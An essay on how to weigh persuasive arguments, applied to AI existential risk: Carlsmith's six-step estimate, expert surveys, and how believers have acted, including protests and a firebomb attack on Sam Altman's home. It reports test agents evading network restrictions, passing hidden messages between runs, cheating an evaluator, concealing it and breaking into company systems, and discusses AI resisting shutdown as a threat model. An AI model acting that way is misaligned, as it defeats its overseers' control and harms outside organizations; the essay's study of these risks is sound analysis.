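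Suppose a donor with $1,000 is 55 percent sure that she should spend it on preventing disease and 45 percent sure that she should spend it on farm animals. Assume for simplicity that only one of the two does any good, and that each dollar does the same amount. If she gives everything to disease prevention, she does $550 worth of good on average but has a 45 percent chance of doing none. If she splits the money evenly, she gives up about 9 percent of that expected good but is certain to do $500 worth.

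A strict maximizer will object that the missing 9 percent consists of people who die or animals that suffer, and that the donor accepts these losses for her own peace of mind. This serious objection gets stronger as she becomes more confident in her goal. If she is 95 percent confident, an even split gives up almost half of the expected good. So the rule is better suited to people who have real doubts about their goal.

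The essay on taking ideas seriously borrows a narrower warning to suspect any conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical. A speculative conclusion depends on a lot of theory that goes beyond what anyone has observed. A fanatical one would justify putting all available resources into a cause even if the cause will probably fail. According to ozymandias, effective altruists generally accept this warning but apply it without much principle.

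Some belief systems limit the damage their most committed members can do by giving them a separate place. In *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, Patel recalls Hobart observing that Christianity can make such people monks. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, ran a company that held other people's deposits.

### Ask people outside the group

Groups that deal with the outside world seem to go wrong less often, as Brennan found of the rationalists. Lewis argues that individuals should also test their ideas on outsiders, because most people who think they have evidence the experts have missed are mistaken. The natural test is to show the evidence to the experts. If it is as strong as it seems, some of them will change their minds, and if none do, the person who found it should give it less weight.

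Yudkowsky consults particular people instead. He once spent a couple of months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought he should find some volunteers and improvise. The script failed badly, and he became reluctant to overrule her when she understood his case and still disagreed. A reader objected that neither of them was an expert on teaching and that they should have asked an experienced teacher. Another replied that one of CFAR's founders had a doctorate in mathematics or science education. The objection still seems fair to Yudkowsky's account, which mentions only the two of them.

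Lewis also warns against counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam is 80 percent sure of something and Beatrice and Charlie are each 40 percent sure. The average is 53 percent. But if Beatrice talks to Adam first and reports 60 percent, the average becomes 60 percent, because Adam's view now counts one and a half times. So it is better to ask outsiders for their views before telling them what everyone else thinks.

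Outsiders tend to reject anything strange, so their rejection is weak evidence that a claim is false. If a friend would call 95 percent of false strange claims nonsense and 90 percent of true ones, her calling a claim nonsense has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, in favor of the claim being false. In February 2020, asking a doctor how the virus spread would have been more useful than asking a friend whether it was silly to worry.

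### One case, several answers

A schoolteacher lives below an old dam. A retired surveyor argues in forty pages online that the dam has a one in five chance of failing this winter, but the state's inspectors say it is safe. She can't find a flaw in his argument, and a storm is due in five days. The surveyor wants her to help him break into the control house and open the gates. This would lower the lake but might drown someone camping downstream.

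| Rule | What it tells her |
|---|---|
| Accept any argument you can't refute | Believe the surveyor |
| Modest epistemology | Believe the inspectors |
| Refuse only where you have been fooled | Nothing, because she has never read about dams before |
| Believe freely, act slowly | Stay with her sister during the storm and keep the house |
| Keep some acts forbidden | Leave the gates alone |
| Don't maximize one thing | Write to the council, but don't quit her job to campaign |
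| Ask people outside the group | Send the forty pages to a dam engineer in another state |

For easy precautions, it hardly matters whom she believes. Suppose she sides with the inspectors and puts the chance of a failure during the storm at 1 in 1,000. If she would have a 30 percent chance of dying in the flood, staying at home carries a 3 in 10,000 risk of death, much greater than the risk of driving to her sister's. If selling the house would cost her $40,000, however, it may make sense at the surveyor's odds but almost certainly not at the inspectors'. She should wait for the engineer's answer before she sells, but it may take three weeks, and the storm will arrive before then.

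The rules conflict most sharply over the gates. Suppose she settles on a 2 percent chance that the dam will fail and kill 100 people. That is an average of two deaths if she does nothing, and she expects an average of half a death if she opens the gates. Her calculation favors the break-in. Lewis would tell her that the inspectors are probably right and her 2 percent is too high. Under Yudkowsky's prohibition, she would leave the gates alone even if she trusted the number, because a person who finds herself justified in risking a stranger's life has probably made a mistake. If she adopts the prohibition, she has to accept that the dam may burst and kill people she could have saved.

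The surveyor also wants her to tell the neighbors that the dam is certain to fail, since nobody will leave over a 2 percent risk. Someone whose only goal was to empty the valley might tell them this lie. A rule against killing doesn't forbid it, so whether she may do it depends on whether she has also ruled out lying. The lie would be hard to undo, because neighbors who leave for nothing are likely to ignore her next warning. She can still give them the surveyor's argument and the inspectors' reply, and tell them that she will be at her sister's.

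## Do the arguments for AI risk deserve to be believed?

In *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010), Will Newsome listed the singularity and threats to human survival among the ideas that people should take more seriously. In a comment, rwallace agreed that the singularity was a good example, but of an idea he considered mistaken and "immensely harmful if not compartmentalized". Neither had much besides arguments to go on. Since then, other people have spelled out the arguments, pollsters have asked thousands of AI researchers about them, and AI systems have done a few of the things the arguments describe.

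### The argument in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the AI risk argument into six steps. He estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had come true. He chose that date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, engineering or persuasion | 65% |
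| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

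The argument depends heavily on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system trying to finish a task will usually benefit from having more money and computers, and from preventing anyone from switching it off. It could therefore work against people even though nobody gave it a wish to rule them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the people cleaning. He is less impressed by the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a smarter species, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape many aspects of the AI systems they build.

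Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1 percent. Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on any such number, because low and high guesses for the steps gave him totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent.

| Estimates | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's own, from 2021 | 5.1% |
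| The same, but with steps 1 and 2 certain | 9.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 certain, step 3 at 80% | 19.8% |
| Steps 1 and 2 certain, step 5 at 5% | 1.2% |
| 50% for every step | 1.6% |
| 95% for every step | 74% |

The people in the second and fourth rows disagree only about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of control, but their totals differ by a factor of eight.

Splitting an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look too unlikely, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A reader who is reluctant to be 99 percent sure of anything will get a lower product each time a writer splits a step in two. When she judges step 5, she may also forget to assume that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith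 therefore treats the product as a lower limit. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three steps at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which gives 4.6 percent, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

### Reasons to ignore the argument

Scott Alexander ignores arguments in fields where many false arguments are convincing and he can't tell them from true ones. AI risk partly fits that description. Nobody has yet lost control of a machine smarter than all of us, so people who think about the risk haven't had the regular correction that a plumber gets when a repair fails.

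The length of the argument is a weaker reason for ignoring it than it seems. Anyone who gives each step an honest probability and multiplies the probabilities together has already allowed for the length. Dismissing the resulting 5 percent because the argument has six steps counts the same objection twice. Distrust of the estimates themselves would be a better reason, and Carlsmith gives some grounds for it. He has a general sense that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

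He also writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, who are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong this selection can be. Before anyone spoke, audience members at the Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5 percent that AI would cause extinction or something similar. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. A newcomer who learns about AI risk from the people most eager to discuss it will hear high estimates even if the arguments are poor.

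Predictions of doom also have a bad record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and Carlsmith himself points to a collection of dire predictions about nuclear war that proved false. The record on extinction is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone alive to check it will find that every such prediction has failed. But many predictions of smaller, survivable disasters have failed too.

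Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a version aimed at AI. Safety advocates worried about AI systems of a certain size, then about systems ten times larger, and both turned out to be safe. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will become catastrophic at one of the next ten increases in size, with each of the ten equally likely. The first increase then carries a 5 percent risk. If five pass safely, the failed warnings should lower her estimate of the total danger from 50 to 33 percent, but her estimate of the risk from the next increase should rise from 5 percent to 5/75, or 6.7 percent.

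### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) made the best-known case for setting aside the argument for AI risk without rebutting it. Nobody foresaw the results of the printing press or fossil fuels when their eras began, he wrote, and nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which meant treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. It distressed him to read that someone had argued himself into worrying about AI. He thought people who keep arguing grow more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society would adapt. He was especially wary of nine-part arguments built from concepts that LessWrong had first discussed eleven years before.

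This is epistemic learned helplessness applied to AI, though Cowen doesn't use the phrase. He still supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it. He also thought that Americans were about to lose their long period of stability whatever they did about AI, so they might as well get something in return.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what it was going to do.

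Alexander tried several ways to rescue Cowen's conclusion. One argument was that major inventions have never killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander's own answer was that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor, which makes the rate about 100 percent. This is the reference class tennis that Newsome had warned about, and neither side can win it. Another argument was that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the chance that aliens are hostile by thinking up more kinds of friendly alien, such as scientists, missionaries or traders short of fuel.

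Alexander is right that uncertainty alone can't make a danger small. But his claim that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent has a similar flaw. If she knows nothing about an approaching alien ship, she would put the chance of attack at one-half if she considered only whether it will attack or not, but at one-third if she considered whether it will attack, trade or fly past. A useful probability has to come from reasons, and Alexander fairly complained that Cowen gave neither a number nor reasons for one.

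Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to describe. If that's true, false stories of doom sound nearly as convincing as true ones, so the feeling of being convinced deserves little weight. But it doesn't establish what anyone should believe to begin with. Alexander put his own estimate of extinction at 33 percent and said he had thought about the question a lot. He didn't break his own rule, which covers only subjects a person knows little about, but he had had no chance to find out whether he judges this subject well.

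### What the experts expect

When Newsome wrote, there was no large poll of AI researchers to consult. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the first of her four surveys in 2016, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the main figures from the next round, whose results came out in September 2026. Two other groups have asked experts about less extreme disasters.

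| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,489 AI researchers (December 2024) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel (May–June 2026) | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of all people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
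| 272 AI experts (late 2025) | Harm such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The third row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the last from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Readers can easily confuse one "10 percent" with another. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions the 272 experts soon after Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone "doesn't seem unreasonable". But the 272 experts' estimate would count an AI disaster smaller than Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures.

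Critics have attacked the polls of researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* blamed the wording of the questions, and Grace has replied that people misunderstand her methods and trust them too little. A more obvious weakness is that only about a tenth of the people contacted for the 2024 round replied, and worried researchers may be more likely to answer. If those who didn't reply would have averaged 2 percent, the overall average would be 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percent, which is much lower than the respondents' 18 percent but still isn't tiny.

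The experts also disagree widely. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates from other lists, ranging from under 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who like Hinton helped to develop modern AI, to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95 percent. Steps 4 and 5 require predicting wars or the collapse of governments, and people who know how to build AI may have no special skill at that. Huemer would tell an outsider to suspend judgment here, but a person who suspends judgment can't treat the danger as zero either.

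Asking a chatbot won't settle the matter. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers'. About 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Adding a chatbot's 10 percent to the researchers' figures would therefore count much the same opinion twice. The more expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which Kauk can't fully explain.

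These numbers are far too large for the argument to be a Pascal's mugging. Bostrom's mugger had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, while the median researcher in 2023 gave AI a 1 in 20 chance of ruining humanity's future. People don't usually ignore a probability even as low as LeCun's upper limit of 1 in 10,000. Aircraft engineers, for example, design against much smaller ones. One person's chance of changing the outcome may still be tiny, but that affects what she should do, not whether the danger is real.

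### From argument to observation

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares said the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Bloomberg's writers called the book the most extreme form of the worry, according to the Greek version of their article, Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. They thought that people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the debate for most of the previous two years, until the summer of 2026. They wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, that it probably won't, and that the odds are still disturbingly high.

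The change followed an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, during tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), between May and July some of the agents got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, the groups found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and outwit it. Anthropic, a rival company, then searched some 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models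 had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

These events bear on some of Carlsmith's steps much more than on others.

Steps 1 and 2 now look close to settled. Persuasion is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, and AI models have already out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations. The incentives are also clear enough. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that AI companies are starting to pursue systems that design better systems, an idea he considers plausible only because of recent progress. The last part of step 1, whether AI systems understand how people gain and keep power, is harder to test.

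The attack gives **step 3** some support. A leading company with every reason to be careful built agents that worked around its restrictions and hid what they were doing. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so even someone who expects AI to be easy to control might have predicted some trouble. Suppose an attack like this was twice as likely if step 3 is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's odds on the step then rise from 40:60 to 80:60, or 57 percent. If steps 1 and 2 are treated as certain, the total probability rises from 9.9 to 14 percent.

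**Step 4** gets a little support from the incident. The agents gained access to other people's systems because it helped them toward a goal, which is how Carlsmith expects power-seeking to begin. But they seem to have been trying to get a better score, and they did nothing close to $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith also expected early incidents to make people more careful. If this one lowers the chance of step 5 from 40 to 28 percent, the total falls from 14 back to 9.9 percent.

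The attack is little evidence for **Step 5**, since OpenAI stopped it. *Who Can Say No?* endorses a panel's warning that this gives no assurance about more capable systems. That is correct, but the attack doesn't show that people would fail to stop those systems either. Faster AI progress would leave less time to correct mistakes. According to *Will AI kill us all* (2026), programs that can already improve their own code "do not by themselves demonstrate" that progress will feed on itself. Conitzer thinks researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for predicting what would happen if it did.

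**Step 6** is mostly a judgment about value, which no incident could settle.

Skeptics in 2026 have focused on the difference between breaking into a computer and killing everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a deadly virus to building with Legos without instructions. He said the whole process fails if a single stage is done at the wrong temperature or in the wrong order. Thomas Larsen, a researcher who worries about AI, answered that a smart enough system could trick a human into doing the work, and Soares suggested that it could use an automated laboratory. Neither answer explains how the system would overcome the many failures Xing describes, though Soares would presumably say that a much smarter system would fail less often.

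Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Carlsmith's steps meet that standard better than the book's thesis does. Agents that never worked around their restrictions would have been evidence against step 3, but nobody can test the claim that everyone will die until it is too late to learn from the result. Yudkowsky's 95 percent confidence is also hard to reach through Carlsmith's six steps. Someone who gave them all the same probability would need to be more than 99 percent sure of each. Yudkowsky would call this calculation an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, since he thinks many routes lead to the same end.

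Some of the people closest to the work have become more worried. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These researchers know things about the systems that outsiders don't, but people often take safety jobs because they were already worried. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has invited viewers to be suspicious of her views because an AI company pays her.

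### What the two norms imply now

A person who practices epistemic learned helplessness can ignore Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares, but she should also ignore Cowen, because his argument for staying calm is outside any field she can judge too. She still has expert opinion and the news. The median expert's estimates range from 2 to 10 percent for disasters of very different sizes, and AI agents have attacked a company against their makers' wishes. In 2010 she could have ignored the argument and gone on thinking the chance was practically zero, but today most of the experts she would defer to disagree.

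Someone who takes ideas seriously has to estimate the probability of each step herself. She could reasonably arrive at 1 percent or 20 percent, depending mostly on her estimates for steps 3 and 5. She doesn't have to accept Soares's near certainty just because she can't refute his book. Her failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that he is right, because nobody's judgment on this subject has been tested much.

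So rwallace's claim that the idea is mistaken looks weaker now than when he made it. His other claim, that the idea does great harm to people who don't keep it apart from the rest of their lives, fits what Salamon saw at CFAR and doesn't depend on whether the idea is true.

The two norms still differ on what should change a person's mind. If a brilliant new essay argued for 60 percent, the first woman would wait to see whether the experts moved, while the second would read it and revise her estimate of whichever step it addressed. The first might learn too late that the essay was right and the danger close, and the second would have to find the mistake herself if it was wrong.

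## How have people acted on AI risk arguments?

Two people can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and draw opposite conclusions about what to do. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe has led people to change careers, give away money, found AI companies and resign from them. Some have stopped saving for old age or gone on hunger strike. Prosecutors say one man who held this belief tried to kill a chief executive.

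### Work and money

Some people have taken jobs reducing AI risk. In 2022, the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, counted about 1,100 in 2025, including roughly 600 technical researchers. The two counts used different methods, so the growth is uncertain, but both are small compared with the several thousand people who worked at OpenAI alone in 2025. Other people fund the work. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical safety research in 2025.

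Some people concluded from the same arguments that they should build AI themselves. In 2015 Sam Altman called it probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, and later that year he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk, another founder, had given $10 million to AI safety research that January. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, which presents itself as one of the more careful companies. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have meant this partly as a taunt, since Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop.

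The founders' reasoning is that someone will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should get there first. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a 30 percent chance of winning the race, and the risk would then be only 10 percent. But it also adds to the competition, so its rivals hurry, and the risk if one of them wins rises to 23 percent. The total is:

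0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 23% = 19.1%

Joining makes the world slightly safer. If the extra competition instead raises the rivals' risk to 25 percent, the total risk is 20.5 percent and the company should have stayed out. Nobody can measure a difference of two points, so people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether the company should join. Founders also stand to gain money and influence by joining, which is a good reason for them to distrust the case for it.

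Resigning usually costs money, which makes it better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

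Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model first learns from huge amounts of text. He said the people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him describing Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. His warning was about what competitive pressure would do later. He also said that today's models pose no risk of extinction and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though people who shared his posts could easily miss both statements.

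Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, so their estimates of the danger can't explain why they chose differently. They seem to disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside such a company or outside it.

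In late July 2026, staff of the major AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with over 1,100 signatures at launch. It called for a mechanism to slow the pace of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. If every company slowed down together, a careful one would no longer have to choose between racing and leaving the field to its rivals. On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposal for slowing down, citing the attack on Hugging Face as a major reason. The letter and the resignation came so soon after the attack that nobody can say how much either contributed to his decision. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* reports that Altman also wrote that companies should start coordinating and that development "should be slower than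 it otherwise could be".

### Study, savings and children

Alice Blair told Forbes in 2025 that she had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid AI would kill her before she could graduate. She became a writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Nate Soares told The Atlantic the same year that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

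Soares's decision follows from his beliefs. If he is 95 percent sure that he won't live to retire, each dollar he saves has a 5 percent chance of being useful. The woman in an earlier example, who put the chance at 20 percent, would be mistaken to copy him. Not saving is still a large bet on his own judgment, because he will be old and poor if he is wrong. Blair took a smaller risk, since her job would also be worth having if the world survived, and people can often return to college.

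A shortened future is a weaker reason against having a child than against saving for a pension, because a child's life is worth something from the start, while a pension pays out only at the end. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, who has long worked in effective altruism, wondered what she should do differently in bringing up the children she already had. She couldn't tell whether the world was about to get much darker or much brighter.

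The most influential pessimistic essay in the community is Yudkowsky's April 1, 2022 announcement of a new strategy for MIRI, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds earns one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent earns almost the same as raising it from 40 to 57 percent, although the second saves about 170 times as many lives on average.

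That makes it a poor way to choose between projects in different worlds, but Yudkowsky wanted to motivate people who thought success was nearly hopeless. He thought they would otherwise give up or bet everything on a doubtful scheme because it was the only one that offered hope. He advised anyone who needed to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend. The date left some readers unsure whether he was joking, and he teased them about it at the end of the post.

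Three months later Anna Salamon published a more practical essay, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* People had told her they were putting parts of their ordinary lives on hold because AI was an emergency. She replied that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. People can skip sleep, exercise and time with friends to meet a deadline next week, but they will be worse off afterward and can't keep it up for ten years.

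A researcher who raises her working week from 45 to 70 hours for six months gains about 650 hours. If burning out afterwards would lose her a year of normal work, about 2,200 hours, the plan increases her expected working hours only if the chance of burnout is below about 30 percent. If she believes, as Coxon says his colleagues did, that the next year or two will decide everything, she has more reason to take the risk.

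Salamon's other principle is that it matters how well people know what to do. When a river is rising, more hours spent filling sandbags mean a higher wall. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, so researchers also need the rest and idle curiosity that help people notice new things, and these are often the first things they give up. This seems right even if time is short.

Later in 2022 Valentine, one of CFAR's founders, wrote in *Here's the exit* that some people were using the end of the world to explain a fear that was already in their bodies. He advised them to calm down first and think about AI afterward. He based this on impressions rather than data, and a frightened person may still be right about AI. But there is little to lose by trying his advice, and people can test it by checking whether their estimate of the risk changes after a month of sleeping well.

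### Hunger strikes and blockades

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had helped block the doors of OpenAI's offices, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, but Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons and Sheremet after a little more than two weeks. They asked the head of DeepMind to say publicly that he would halt work on the most advanced models if the other major companies did too, which was a much smaller demand than a shutdown.

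The group Stop AI, which wants to end the development of advanced AI, blockaded OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested some of its members. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk and handed OpenAI CEO Sam Altman a subpoena to testify at the members' trial. Later that month OpenAI told staff to stay inside after hearing of a threat from a man who had been part of the group. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (2026) reports that Stop AI says it removed its co-founders for "provocative statements regarding violence". Other protests have been lawful. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the group Stop the AI Race demonstrated peacefully outside OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the attack on Altman's house.

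Hunger strikers risk their own health, and people who block a door accept arrest. Both kinds of protest give other people time to argue back, and the protesters can stop if they turn out to be wrong.

### The attack on Altman's house

At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's San Francisco home and set an outer gate alight. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, authorities say, Daniel Moreno-Gama threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Moreno-Gama, then 20, was a community college student from Texas who worked part-time at a pizzeria. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes a document that authorities attribute to him, in which he writes that if he is going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The FBI says the document also listed names and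 addresses of apparent AI executives and investors.

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and his lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

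In July the lawyer said the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial, but that the defense was not asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, and no jury has considered the case. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors have complained that the defense blacked out most of a doctor's report, while the defense says it handed over everything it intended to use.

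In January, before the attack, Moreno-Gama said on a podcast under a pseudonym that he had read Yudkowsky and hoped he was wrong, but came to see that very few of Yudkowsky's main criticisms had been refuted. According to Independent en Español's *El sospechoso del ataque a Sam Altman*, he also said then that he understood the frustration behind attacking technology executives, but thought it impractical and not worth it, and that people should exhaust every peaceful means before even considering violence.

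He had followed the rule of believing what he couldn't refute, and his reason not to attack anyone was only that violence wouldn't work yet. Someone who reasons like this has to keep deciding whether peaceful means have run out, and his answer is likely to change as he becomes more frightened. In "A Eulogy for Man", one of six essays he published between January and March, he praised a figure he called the Warrior, who is willing to kill for his ideas. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reproduces parts of the essay.

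Before the attack, he posted about 34 messages on the open online forum of PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was time to act, and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI, another activist group, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone said yes. Both groups condemned the attack, and PauseAI said he was never a member.

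Other threats have less to do with extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who tried and failed to get into Anthropic, told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its executives, and left without violence or arrest. It isn't clear whether he was making a threat or passing on a warning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the people who cheered the attack on Altman were mostly members of the general public with no interest in existential risk.

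### Does the argument justify violence?

The case for violence combines the AI risk argument with an expected-value calculation:

1. If AI kills everyone, more than 8 billion people will die.
2. Killing one executive might make this slightly less likely.
3. If it lowers the probability by only one in a billion, it saves 8 lives on average and costs one.
4. The killing is therefore justified.

The danger itself is not a Pascal's mugging, but the third step has the same structure. The same reasoning can also count against the killing. Suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the killing will lower the risk by one in a billion or raise it by two in a billion. Then it causes 0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 8 = 4 deaths on average, in addition to the victim's. The result depends on whether the attack lowers or raises the risk, which the attacker has almost no way of knowing.

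Attacking a chief executive probably wouldn't help, because the company can replace them and its rivals would carry on. Yudkowsky has called for an international treaty that governments would enforce, if necessary by bombing a data center that breaks it. He responded to the attack with a LessWrong post titled *only law can prevent extinction*. Force used to enforce a treaty differs from force by individuals, though some people think it inconsistent to support one and oppose the other. A treaty would apply to every company, and anyone could avoid the force by obeying it, whereas a firebomb doesn't stop anyone from building AI somewhere else.

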